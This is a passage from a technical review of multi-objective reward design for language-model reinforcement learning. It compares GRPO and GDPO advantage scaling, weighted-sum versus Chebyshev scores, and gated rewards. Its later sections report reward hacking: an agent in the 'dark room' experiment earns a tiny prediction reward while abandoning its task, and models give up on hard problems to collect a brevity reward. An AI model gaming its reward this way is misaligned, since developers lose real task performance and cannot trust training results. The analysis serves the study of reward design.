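Training a language model often removes the tie, because many methods penalise the model for drifting from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) show in *SURF* that with this penalty each set of weights has exactly one best policy, and that every point on the front (of average rewards after the penalty) is the best for some weights. The problem becomes convex when it is rewritten in terms of how often the policy visits each state and takes each action, although it is not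 convex in the policy's probabilities. The argument assumes that the policy can take on any probabilities and that it visits every state sometimes, but a real network only approximates these assumptions.

Suppose a model is equally likely to write each of the three programs before training, and the penalty has a strength of 1. The best policy then gives each program a probability proportional to *e* raised to its weighted total. With equal weights, the model writes A and B 42% of the time each and C 16% of the time, for an average reward of about (4.8, 4.8). The weighted sum therefore reaches a balanced average by writing a useless program, A or B, 84% of the time.

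In the example, evenly spaced weights also give unevenly spaced results. Raising *w* from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the average from (4.8, 4.8) to (8.3, 1.5), while raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 only moves it from (9.5, 0.4) to (9.9, 0.1). To fix this, Jiang and colleagues train at several weights, measure the distances between neighbouring results, and then choose new weights that even out the gaps.

### When every attempt has to be good

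Whether an average of (5, 5) is better than (4, 4) depends on whether the average or each individual outcome matters. If a company cares only about its total income from two products over a year, a good month for one can make up for a bad month for the other. But a customer who receives one program can't use the average of A and B. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a treatment that trades off cure against side effects, where each patient cares about their own outcome, not the average across patients.

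We can average each component over many attempts and then score the averages (the *scalarised expected return*), or score each attempt and then average the scores (the *expected scalarised return*). *AETDICE* (2026) notes that the order makes no difference for a weighted sum, but does for a non-linear score. An example of a non-linear score is one that counts a program as acceptable only if it gets at least 4 on both components.

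| Policy | Average scores | Do the averages pass? | Acceptable programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always write C | (4, 4) | yes | 100% |
| Write A or B with equal probability | (5, 5) | yes | 0% |

*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) uses a required minimum on each objective as an example of a non-linear preference. It recommends scoring each run separately when the user benefits from a single run, and scoring the average result on each objective when the benefit comes from many runs.

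Methods that keep components separate can make the same mistake. Suppose a search records each model's average score for working and its average score for security. A model that writes A or B at random then dominates a model that always writes C, so the search discards the only useful model. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) shows that the Pareto front contains a best choice for any score that rises with every component, but this guarantee applies to scores computed from averages. Someone who needs every attempt to be good has to record how often a single attempt does well on both components.

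A third option is to score each time step and add up the results, which *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes as the default in ordinary reinforcement learning. Suppose an agent earns (4, 0) on its first step and (0, 4) on its second, and the score is the lower of the two components. Scoring the episode's total, (4, 4), gives 4, while scoring each step gives 0 both times. Scoring each step makes sense when a bad combination does harm at the moment it occurs.

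Scoring whole episodes non-linearly creates a problem for standard methods such as Q-learning, which estimates the future return of each action. These methods rely on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation as the immediate reward plus the value of what follows. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the equation no longer holds when the score is not additive. One more point of security may be worth a lot or nothing, depending on what the agent has already collected. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) describes a method that avoids this problem by applying the score to the rewards so far plus those still to come.

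The problem is smaller for language models trained with GRPO, since a program usually scores the complete response and the update needs only that one number. A developer could pay 1 point for each response that gets at least 4 on both components and nothing otherwise. This is a single scalar reward, and it selects C. (It's also coarse, so it gives no guidance until some response passes.)

### What a single reward can express

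In "Reward is enough" (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that maximising reward is sufficient for intelligence and all the abilities that go with it. By reward they meant a single number, which they wrote "can represent weighted combinations of objectives" as well as trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. In "Scalar reward is not enough" (2022), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied that no linear weighting favours the trade-offs in a concave part of the Pareto front. They added that a single number can't represent some preferences, such as strict priority of one objective over another.

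The objection about concave fronts holds for weighted sums but not for scalar rewards in general. A reward can be any function of the complete outcome, including the gated reward that selects C. A scalar reward is enough whenever the developer can give each complete outcome a number such that the better of any two policies always has the higher average.

Strict priority sometimes meets this condition for individual responses. Suppose a right answer always matters more than brevity, correctness is either 0 or 1, and brevity runs from 0 to 1. Then 2 × correctness + brevity ranks every pair of responses as intended, because a right answer gets at least 2 and a wrong one at most 1. If correctness is continuous, no formula works, because each level of correctness would need its own stretch of the number line to leave room for differences in brevity, and there are too many levels to fit.

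Even the formula that works for individual responses fails for whole policies. A policy that is right 90% of the time and always brief scores 2.8 on average, while one that is right 95% of the time and never brief scores 1.9, so training favors the less accurate policy.

A scalar reward also can't express a preference for mixing as such. Suppose A and B are two ways of allocating a scarce good, each of which gives everything to one of two groups, and a planner thinks that tossing a coin is fairer than always choosing either one. The coin toss earns the average of the rewards for A and B, which can't be higher than both. So no reward for individual outcomes makes the coin toss strictly best. (A score of the averages can, and so can a penalty on the policy itself, as the KL example showed.)

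Vamplew and colleagues also make a more practical argument, using the example of a self-driving car whose reward combines travel time, comfort, safety and fuel. If fuel becomes much more expensive, a car trained on the combined reward has to learn again from a new one, whereas a system that has already learned policies for several trade-offs can switch between them. This is true even if the front has no dents. It is a good reason to record the components and perhaps to train several policies, but it doesn't show that training any one of them requires more than a scalar reward. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2023) add in *Scalar Reward is Not Enough*, a short summary of the argument, that it is typically easier to specify several objectives than one number that captures everything. That seems plausible, though they argue for it rather than test it.

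### Looking for concave fronts in practice

A concave front is easy to build. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, used a standard example called Deep Sea Treasure, in which a submarine looks for treasure and loses a point for every step. More distant treasures are worth more, and each of the ten treasures corresponds to one Pareto-optimal solution.

One experiment compared three versions of Q-learning. Two combined the components into a single number, one with a weighted sum and the other with the Chebyshev score, and each was trained separately for each of 11 sets of weights. The third, Pareto Q-learning, keeps the components separate and learns a set of non-dominated solutions in a single run.

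| Method | Solutions found, out of 10 | Hypervolume (best possible 801.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.7 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.3 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.8 |

The weighted sum found only the nearest and the farthest treasure, as expected from the geometry. *Hypervolume* is a common measure of how much of the space of possible scores a set of solutions dominates. The weighted sum reached 97% of the maximum hypervolume with two of the ten solutions, so a method can have a high hypervolume and still miss nearly all the compromises.

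The poor result for Chebyshev is more surprising, since in theory it can reach all ten. Part of the reason may be that this version of Q-learning chooses actions by applying the Chebyshev score to its estimates of future returns, which runs into the problem with the Bellman equation. Shah and Jeewa also saw both single-number methods find solutions during training and then lose them.

The averaging objection applies here too. The one solution that Pareto Q-learning missed has a treasure value of 6.78 and a step penalty of 7.46 (both discounted for delay). A submarine that went to the farthest treasure on about a third of its trips and to the nearest on the rest would average the same treasure value with a step penalty of about 3.5. So the treasures in between are worth seeking only if each trip has to balance treasure against steps.

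Shah and Jeewa's other test, Four-Room, has three components and a front of unknown shape. The weighted sum did better than Chebyshev there, finding 12 solutions to 9, with a hypervolume of 71.4 to 49. They couldn't run Pareto Q-learning because it stores a table entry for every combination of state and action, and there were too many combinations.

Newer methods don't need such a table. In *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025) combine the Chebyshev score with an actor-critic method, in which one part of the system chooses actions and another estimates their returns. They prove a limit on how many samples the method needs to get close to a policy that no small change can improve on every component at once. This guarantee is local, so a much better policy may exist further away. In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang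 and colleagues (2026) present a set of simulated city-planning problems, some designed to have non-convex fronts, and apply a smoothed Chebyshev score to them. They test each policy without randomness, which rules out mixing.

None of this shows whether concave fronts matter when people train language models. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* that they do, because fixed weights miss the concave parts of a front and text generation makes the relation between a model's parameters and its scores highly non-convex. But as the results on mixing show, a non-convex relation doesn't imply that the front has concave parts, and their experiments don't check the front's shape.

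They propose two ways of changing the reward during training, and test them mainly on an 8-billion-parameter model that solves mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. After each step, one method multiplies the total reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is higher if the model has extended the front found so far. This leaves the ratio between the weights unchanged, so it can't make the sum favour a different trade-off. It should have even less effect in GRPO, because scaling the advantages cancels any factor that multiplies every total. The differences they report with GRPO are probably noise, unless their version omits that scaling.

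The other method does change the weights. It computes a separate gradient for each component and raises the weight of components whose gradient is large and points in the same direction as the others. With GRPO, it reached 83.6% accuracy with 650 tokens per response and a clarity of 98.0%. The best of three fixed weightings for accuracy also reached 83.6%, but with 831 tokens and a clarity of 94.8%. (These are averages over the non-dominated checkpoints of each run.)

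The choice of training settings made about as much difference as the changing weights. Lu and colleagues also trained with fixed weights in the experiments for their other method, under somewhat different settings, and one of those runs reached 83.7% accuracy with 650 tokens and a clarity of 97.0%. They also report that their methods brought limited gains on two other models, where shorter responses did reduce accuracy. The shape of the front would matter most in those cases.

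*Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to a direct test. A *harness* is everything around a language model that turns it into an agent, such as its prompts, tools and control code. Yu and colleagues evolve harnesses for writing code that must pass functional tests and withstand a known attack. They choose several sets of weights and store the best harness so far for each. A language model reads records of a stored harness's failures and edits it. The new version replaces up to two stored harnesses, chosen from those for the same or similar weights, if its Chebyshev score is better than theirs.

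They also tried other rules for accepting a new harness while keeping the rest of the system the same. The figures are percentages of about 30 tasks, averaged over three runs.

| Rule for accepting a new harness | Works | Secure | Both on the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evolution | 66.7 | 56.7 | 46.7 |
| Better at working | 73.3 | 60.0 | 56.7 |
| Better at security | 70.0 | 66.7 | 46.7 |
| Hard constraint | 70.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
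| Better weighted sum | 70.0 | 73.3 | 70.0 |
| Better Chebyshev score | 76.7 | 93.3 | 76.7 |

Chebyshev did best, but a concave front can't be the reason. The harness it found beats the weighted-sum result on both components, so a weighted sum would also have scored it higher if the search had found it. In a separate run that used the Chebyshev search without the other parts of the system, the front held only two harnesses in the early generations, and a front needs at least three points to be concave. By the last generation, a single harness was best on both components. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their fronts were narrow, and credit the gain to constant pressure on whichever component is furthest behind. On that account, Chebyshev would improve the search, not reach trade-offs that a weighted sum can't select. Its lead over the weighted sum is also only about two tasks in 30.

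The last column shows why the separate averages are not enough. With selection on security alone, 70.0% of the programs worked and 66.7% were secure, but only 46.7% both worked and were secure. Those two averages are consistent with any joint figure from 36.7% to 66.7%. Yu and colleagues still search on the separate averages, because these show the editing model which property failed, but they also report the joint figure. In the Chebyshev run, every program that worked was also secure.

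### One network, many tasks

The same dispute has a longer history in multi-task learning, where a single network learns several tasks and the components are its results on each task. The usual method adds up the tasks' losses (measures of error) and follows the gradient of the sum. Critics worry that tasks can conflict, so that a step that helps one hurts another.

Two well-known alternatives change the step. Suppose a network has two parameters, and task 1 improves fastest in the direction (3, 0) and task 2 in the direction (−1, 1). These directions sum to (2, 1). Multiplying a step by a task's direction, parameter by parameter, and adding the results shows how the step affects that task. For the sum, this gives +6 for task 1 and −1 for task 2, so task 2 gets worse.

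PCGrad removes the conflict between gradients before adding them. If two tasks' gradients point more than 90 degrees apart, as they do here, it subtracts from each gradient the part that points against the other. This turns (3, 0) into (1.5, 1.5), which no longer affects task 2, and (−1, 1) into (0, 1), which no longer affects task 1. The step is their sum, (1.5, 2.5). With more than two tasks, PCGrad goes through the other tasks in random order for each gradient.

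MGDA, the Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm, searches for a step that improves every task by finding the shortest weighted average of the tasks' gradients. In this case, the weights are about 0.29 on task 1 and 0.71 on task 2, which gives the step (0.18, 0.71). If the shortest average has length zero, no direction improves all the tasks at once, and MGDA stops.

| Method | Step | Effect on task 1 | Effect on task 2 |
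|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | (2, 1) | +6 | −1 |
| PCGrad | (1.5, 2.5) | +4.5 | +1 |
| MGDA | (0.18, 0.71) | +0.53 | +0.53 |

On a concave stretch of the front, a small move to either side raises the weighted total, so training on the sum drifts towards one end. MGDA can stay on the concave stretch because it stops when no direction improves both tasks. But it stops at the first such point it reaches, so the developer can't easily choose the trade-off.

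*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared PCGrad, MGDA and several other methods with the plain sum on three image datasets and on simulated robot tasks, using standard measures against overfitting for all of them. None of the methods consistently beat the sum. On a set of 50 robot tasks, a run took about 15 hours with the sum and more than a week with PCGrad or MGDA.

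Kurin and colleagues suggest that the special methods looked good in earlier work because they stop too soon. If the two gradients were (3, 0) and (−1, 0), training on the sum would continue, with gradient (2, 0), but both PCGrad and MGDA would stop. Stopping early reduces overfitting, but other ways of reducing it take less computation.

A year later, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, proved that weighted sums can miss some trade-offs, at least in small linear networks. Their network has a shared layer followed by a separate output for each task. If the shared layer is at least as wide as the number of tasks, every task can reach its own optimum at once, so the front is a single point and any positive weights lead to it. If the layer is narrower, the tasks compete for its capacity. For a width of one and for a width one below the number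 of tasks, Hu and colleagues show that the achievable results form several intersecting surfaces. Balanced solutions can lie in the valleys where these surfaces meet, and no weighted sum selects them.

Hu and colleagues checked this with three tasks from a robot-arm dataset and a shared layer of width one. They trained 100,000 networks, each with a random weighting of the tasks, and the results clustered near the corners and edges of the front, where one or two tasks do well at the expense of the rest. MGDA found a balanced solution in the middle. They also point out that choosing at random between two networks makes the front convex again, so the averaging objection also applies to their result.

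The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Kurin and colleagues found that on one of their image datasets, without measures against overfitting, the sum and most of the other methods rapidly drove every task's training loss towards its optimum. That is close to the case in which Hu and colleagues' front shrinks to a point and no trade-off remains. Kurin and colleagues also mostly judged methods by average performance over tasks, which is itself a sum and does not favour balanced results. So the sum works well when the network is big enough for all its tasks, but can miss balanced solutions when the network is too small.

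More recent evidence from language models doesn't favour MGDA. Lu and colleagues compared their own methods with PAMA, which applies MGDA's shortest-average rule to language models. With GRPO, PAMA reached only 36% accuracy with responses of more than 1,900 tokens, while fixed weights reached about 83% with responses less than half as long. PAMA's code was not public, so they rebuilt it from its description, and an error in doing so could explain some of these results. But the rule itself has a weakness that could also produce them. If every response in a batch gets the same score on one component, that component's gradient is zero. The shortest average then puts all the weight on that component, and the model learns nothing from the batch about the others.

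## Keeping rewards separate in reinforcement learning of language models

MGDA and PCGrad need a separate gradient for every component, which takes a lot of computation for a large language model. Most methods for language models instead keep the rewards separate for part of the calculation and add them up before the update.

Keeping rewards separate makes no difference to training unless the method does something to them that fixed weights can't, because the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients. Computing a training signal for each reward and then adding the signals with fixed weights gives the same update as adding the rewards first with those weights. The same holds for each response. In a hypothetical group of four responses to a mathematics problem, response P was right and well formatted but long. It was 0.5 above average for correctness, 0.25 above for format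 and 0.125 below for brevity, and these add up to the 0.625 by which its total exceeded the average.

### What GDPO changes

GDPO changes the scaling. Within a group of rollouts for one question, the two formulas are

GRPO advantage = (total − mean of the totals) ÷ spread of the totals

GDPO advantage = the sum, over all rewards *k*, of *w*ₖ × (*r*ₖ − mean of *r*ₖ) ÷ spread of *r*ₖ

where *r*ₖ is the rollout's reward *k* and the spread is the standard deviation within the group. GDPO then divides all the advantages in a training batch by their spread across the batch, so that adding rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Liu and colleagues found that training occasionally failed to converge without this last step.

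Liu and colleagues introduce GDPO with an example of two rollouts and two yes-or-no rewards worth one point each. Suppose the first rollout earns nothing. If the second earns one reward, GRPO gives the pair advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the second earns both rewards, GRPO gives the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the larger gap. GDPO gives −0.71 and 0.71 in the first case but −1.41 and 1.41 in the second. They argue that earning both rewards should produce the stronger signal.

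In this example, the division causes the problem, not the addition. Without the division, GRPO gives −0.5 and 0.5 in the first case and −1 and 1 in the second, the same proportions as GDPO. Both methods also favour the same rollout. With two rollouts, yes-or-no rewards and equal weights, GDPO only changes how strongly each question counts in the batch.

With more rollouts, GDPO can change the ranking. Suppose one of four rollouts earns the first reward and two others earn the second.

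| Rollout | First reward | Second reward | Total | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

GRPO ties the first three rollouts, while GDPO favours the rarer success. But GDPO is still using a weighted sum. Its formula multiplies each reward by *w*ₖ divided by that reward's spread, and the spreads here are 0.50 and 0.58, so the first reward counts about 15% more than the second. A plain sum with those weights would produce the same ranking. What GDPO adds is that the weights adjust to each group. (Within a group it still can't put a compromise from a concave part of the front first.)

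A yes-or-no reward has the largest spread when half the rollouts earn it. In a group of 16, a reward that either 1 or 15 rollouts earn counts about twice as much as one that 8 earn.

Rare successes aren't always the important ones. In the mathematics example, GRPO gave the same advantage to response Q, which was wrong but well formatted and short, as to R, which was correct. GDPO's scaling removes the points the developer assigned (1 for correctness, 0.5 each for format and brevity), so the developer has to restore them as weights. With those weights, Q's advantage is 0.32 and R's is 0.18, because Q was the only short response. With equal weights, Q's advantage is 1.50, the highest in the group, above that of P, which was correct and well formatted.

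GDPO can also leave ties in place. In *BalCapRL*, a paper on training models to describe images, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove that GRPO can't distinguish between reward combinations with the same total. They also prove that GDPO doesn't have this particular limitation, but it has others. Liu and colleagues discuss three rollouts where the first two earn one reward and the third earns the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO's advantages are all zero. They write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages. That is true of each reward taken alone, since the three rollouts get 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first reward and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for the second. But with equal weights these cancel, so GDPO's advantages are also zero.

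Zero is arguably right, since the developer valued the two rewards equally and every rollout earned one of them. If the first reward has twice the weight, both methods give 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15.

### Can separate scaling free a stuck model?

Because GDPO's weights depend on how often the model succeeds, it optimizes a different objective from the original total. With yes-or-no rewards and large groups, the objective for each question is still a single number, the sum of *w*ₖ × 2 arcsin √*p*ₖ, where *p*ₖ is the success rate on reward *k*. Its local optima may be better or worse than those of the total.

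The earlier example of the two file formats can show both. Using the new format for both jobs gave a reward of 3, and using the old one for both gave 2. But a model that started with the new format 30% of the time drifted to the old one, because it had to start above 40% to move toward the new one.

Suppose GDPO scales the two payoffs separately and the developer applies weights of 3 and 2. At the start, 9% of programs use only the new format and 49% use only the old one. Scaling multiplies the rarer success by 3.5 and the more common one by 2.0. The pull towards the new format becomes 3 × 3.5 × 0.3, or about 3.1, and the pull towards the old one becomes 2 × 2.0 × 0.7, or 2.8. The model now escapes the trap, as it would from any starting point above about 24%. But if the developer leaves the weights equal, scaling removes the difference between the payoffs of 3 and 2, and the model has to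 start above 50%, which is worse than with the plain sum.

Scaling rewards separately can free a model from a local optimum, but it can also create one. The published experiments don't start from a known local optimum, so their results don't show whether a model escaped one or benefited from better-balanced weights or steadier training.

### Tool calling, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on tool calling, where a model must call the right functions with the right arguments. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on 4,000 examples for 100 steps, with four rollouts per question, and averaged the results over five runs. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3.

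| Model | Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5 billion | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5 billion | GRPO without dividing by the spread | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5 billion | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion | untrained | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3 billion | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3 billion | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO did better on both measures, though either method produced most of the improvement over the untrained models. The 0% is the most informative figure. Correctness has six times the range of format, so it dominates the sum. When GRPO divides by the spread, groups that tie on correctness still give format a full-sized signal. Without the division, that signal is small compared with those from other groups, which probably explains why the model never learned the format.

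If unequal ranges are the main problem, a developer could fix it by giving the format reward a larger fixed weight. The tool-calling comparison didn't include such a run, so it doesn't show how much of GDPO's lead depends on adjusting the weights group by group.

In the mathematics experiments, the second reward was 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens and 0 for a longer one. Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps with 16 rollouts per question and tested them on five benchmarks. GDPO produced fewer overlong responses than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. GDPO was more accurate in ten, GRPO was more accurate in four, and they tied in one. GDPO's four losses and the tie all involved the two stronger models.

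On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, every trained model was less accurate than its untrained version. The smallest model went from 29.8% to 29.4% with GDPO and to 23.1% with GRPO. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model went from 63.7% to 56.9% with GDPO and to 54.6% with GRPO. But the trained models were far briefer, exceeding the length limit on at most 11% of AIME responses, compared with 71% to 92% for the untrained versions. GDPO therefore still traded accuracy for brevity, but on better terms than GRPO. Part of its lead on the smallest model arose because the correctness reward in the GRPO run started to fall after about 400 steps.

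For code, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained with two rewards, one for the share of tests passed and one for staying within the length limit, and then with a third for running without errors. With two rewards, the GDPO model passed more tests than the GRPO model on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points. With three rewards, the shares of tests passed were within 0.7 points of each other, but the GDPO model's programs had fewer errors and its responses exceeded the length limit less often.

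Adding the third reward lowered GDPO's pass rate on all four benchmarks, from 71.2% to 69.4% on one and from 48.4% to 45.1% on another, while GRPO's rose on three of them. We would expect this if each new reward takes an equal share of GDPO's update away from the others.

### Comparisons by other teams

Teams proposing other methods have tested GRPO and GDPO as baselines, so they have little reason to favour one over the other. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tool-calling experiment with a newer version of the benchmark. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested writing SQL database queries and following instructions with many constraints. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to talk to simulated dementia patients, and another language model graded the quality of care. The table gives average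 scores out of 100.

| Task and model size | Team | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5 billion | He and colleagues | 31.3 | 32.6 | 33.8 |
| Tool calling, 3 billion | He and colleagues | 34.6 | 36.3 | 35.6 |
| SQL, 3 billion | Zhai and colleagues | 53.9 | 65.4 | 67.3 |
| SQL, 7 billion | Zhai and colleagues | 69.3 | 70.9 | 71.6 |
| Instructions, 4 billion | Zhai and colleagues | 58.3 | 61.1 | 61.4 |
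| Instructions, 7 billion | Zhai and colleagues | 50.2 | 56.5 | 56.7 |
| Dementia care, 9 billion | Song and colleagues | 47 | 67 | 74 |

GDPO is ahead in six of the seven rows, mostly by a small margin. On instruction following, its lead is smaller than the variation between training runs. Liu and colleagues attribute GDPO's success to preserving more distinct advantage values, especially when there are many rewards. The instruction-following result counts against this explanation, because each prompt had between five and thirteen rewards, the most of any task here. However, all of those rewards were yes-or-no, so their ranges were already equal.

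Separate scaling made a larger difference where the rewards had different units. In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion language model, which fills in several tokens at once, to be both accurate and fast. Their accuracy reward for mathematics was −1 or 1, and their speed reward was the number of tokens per step. With separate scaling, the model solved 90.3% of grade-school problems at 5.58 tokens per step. Without it, the model was less accurate and slower, solving 85.3% at 4.96 tokens per step. Before this training, the model solved 88.9% at 2.85 tokens per step.

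### Why the easier reward wins

In the mathematics runs, both methods reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, and correctness fell during that time. One reason is that a model can learn to shorten its answers faster than it can learn to solve problems, because it can learn to stop sooner on every problem at once but has to learn to solve different problems in different ways.

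Summing the rewards also favours brevity more than the weights suggest. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 and staying within the limit has a weight of *w*. A model that shortens its response to fit the limit gains *w* but loses whatever accuracy the extra reasoning provided, so its expected reward rises whenever accuracy falls by less than *w*. With *w* = 1, the reward rises even if the model goes from nearly always right to always wrong. With *w* = 0.25, the model earns more by giving up and answering briefly on any problem it solves less than a quarter of the time.

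This explains why moderate changes in the weights have so little effect. Liu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Lowering the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 points, and the share clearly rose only at 0.25.

A gated reward, given only if the response is also correct, replaced the length reward. The total is then correctness × (1 + *w* × brevity), where brevity is 1 within the limit and 0 beyond it. Shortening a response to fit the limit therefore raises the expected reward only if the model keeps more than 1/(1 + *w*) of its accuracy, which is half for *w* = 1 and 80% for *w* = 0.25. If the model solves a problem 20% of the time, the plain sum with *w* = 0.25 favours giving up with a short answer, while the gated reward favours shortening only if the model still solves the problem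 more than 16% of the time.

The gate made a clear difference on AIME for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Accuracy on AIME | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, plain length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, plain length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, gated length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, gated length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

On this set of 30 problems, GDPO with the gate was the only trained version that beat the untrained model, and it kept nearly 88% of its responses within the length limit. Its lead of 2.3 points amounts to less than one problem. With the gate, lowering the length weight steadily raised the share of overlong responses, as a developer would expect.

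The gate helped GRPO less. It raised accuracy on AIME but lowered it on three of the other four benchmarks and left it unchanged on the last. The best result came from using the gate and separate scaling together, though the gate doesn't require separate scaling, because it produces a single number that any method can train on.

Other teams use different gates. Ye and colleagues reward good writing in an image description only if its length is close enough to a reference description's. They chose this over a penalty that grows with the difference in length, because such a penalty pulls the model towards the reference length before it has explored other ways of describing the image. Song and colleagues use a veto: if a safety judge finds a serious violation in a conversation, the conversation gets a fixed negative advantage regardless of its other rewards. Adding only the veto to GDPO cut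 violations from 7.6% to 2.8% and lowered the quality of care from 0.74 to 0.72.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (the practical account subtitled *What Broke & Why*), describes a smoother gate for an agent that answers questions by searching. F1, a score between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent's answer overlaps with the correct one. Four other terms concern behaviour, such as whether the retrieved text supports the answer and how many searches the agent made. The reward is

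F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (sum of the behaviour terms)

where σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ). The multiplier on behaviour is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect one. With a plain sum, the training score had risen to about 0.50 by step 1,000 while accuracy on held-out questions fell from about 26.8% to 19.9%. A comparison run without the gate also did worse than the gated one.

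A smooth gate gives partly right answers partial credit and leaves fewer groups tied. Verma argues that the gate has to be smooth to keep the reward differentiable, but these methods never differentiate the reward. They only multiply it by the gradient of the response's log-probability.

With any gate of this kind, a model that never gets a question right learns nothing from the behaviour terms, as Verma notes, because the gate stays shut. A gate also switches off penalties, so in the formula above, an agent with a completely wrong answer isn't penalised for making a hundred useless searches.

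### When scaling amplifies the wrong reward

Dividing by the spread can turn a tiny reward into the main one. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) studied this mainly in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent carries out household tasks. The agent received 10 points for success and 0 for failure. It also had to predict what it would observe next, and it received 0.1 times the change in its prediction accuracy from one step to the next. Over an episode, these smaller rewards add up to at most 0.1 points, or 1% of the reward for success.

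Wang reports that that small reward made training collapse in all eleven runs that kept it and used GRPO's usual scaling. By the end of the ALFWorld runs, the agent's predictions were nearly perfect, but it almost never succeeded. It had found the "dark room", a situation so uneventful that it could predict everything.

The explanation takes one line of algebra. If every rollout in a group fails, success contributes nothing to the differences between them. Let *s* be the prediction score and λ its weight. The advantage is then

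λ(*s* − mean of *s*) ÷ (λ × spread of *s*) = (*s* − mean of *s*) ÷ spread of *s*

and λ has disappeared. Making the reward smaller doesn't help unless other small differences, such as penalties for invalid actions, become larger than it. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the final success rate was at most 1% with each. Removing only the division by the spread brought success back to the level of a run without the prediction reward.

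The effect was probably stronger here than in ordinary training on whole responses. Wang's software pooled the values from every step of every rollout in a group, up to 200 in total, and one value among 200 can be scaled to about 14. With one score for each of four rollouts, the limit is 1.5.

Without the same division, the tool-calling model produced no correct formats. The two results are consistent because in both cases the division enlarges a small reward whenever the main reward is tied. This helped when the small reward was for a format the developer needed, but did harm when the agent could earn it without doing the task.

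Wang's experiments used GRPO. GDPO's behaviour would depend on where the developer applies the 0.1 weight on the prediction reward. If the weight is part of the reward, GDPO cancels it in every group, including those with successes, which is worse than GRPO. If GDPO applies the weight after scaling, as in Liu and colleagues' formula, the prediction reward stays small next to success. But if every group in a batch fails, the final division by the batch's spread enlarges the prediction reward again.

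Gating the prediction reward on success should prevent this, because the reward would then be zero for every rollout in a group where all of them failed. The LightningRL team instead discarded questions that no rollout answered correctly, since only speed would have mattered in those groups. In Wang's setting, skipping failed groups only partly solved the problem.

Verma provides more direct evidence against separate scaling. For the search agent, Verma scaled the five reward terms separately within each group and then combined them. This method, Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization, has the same abbreviation as GDPO but a different full name. None of the four versions beat the earlier agent, which trained on the gated total.

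| Version | What it scaled separately | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | the five original terms | failed |
| G2 | terms for search strategy | unstable, crashed |
| G3 | gated strategy terms | no learning, ran out of memory near step 213 |
| G4 | terms based on the value of further searches | no learning by about step 250 |

Of Verma's two explanations, dilution of the signal from F1 fits better than correlation between the terms. Separate scaling changes the weights, and with five equally weighted terms, correctness accounts for about a fifth of the update and four terms about behaviour account for the rest. Verma argues that correlation makes the separate signals partly cancel, because an agent that searches well tends to support its answers better but also to make more searches. But the signals would also cancel in a plain sum, because the identity at the start applies to correlated rewards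 too.

These runs are weak evidence about GDPO in general. Two of the four ended in technical failures, and Verma gives no best score for the first two. The later versions also changed both what the terms measured and how the method scaled them. But the runs do show that separate scaling can undo the priority a developer built into a total.

### Weights that follow the stage of training

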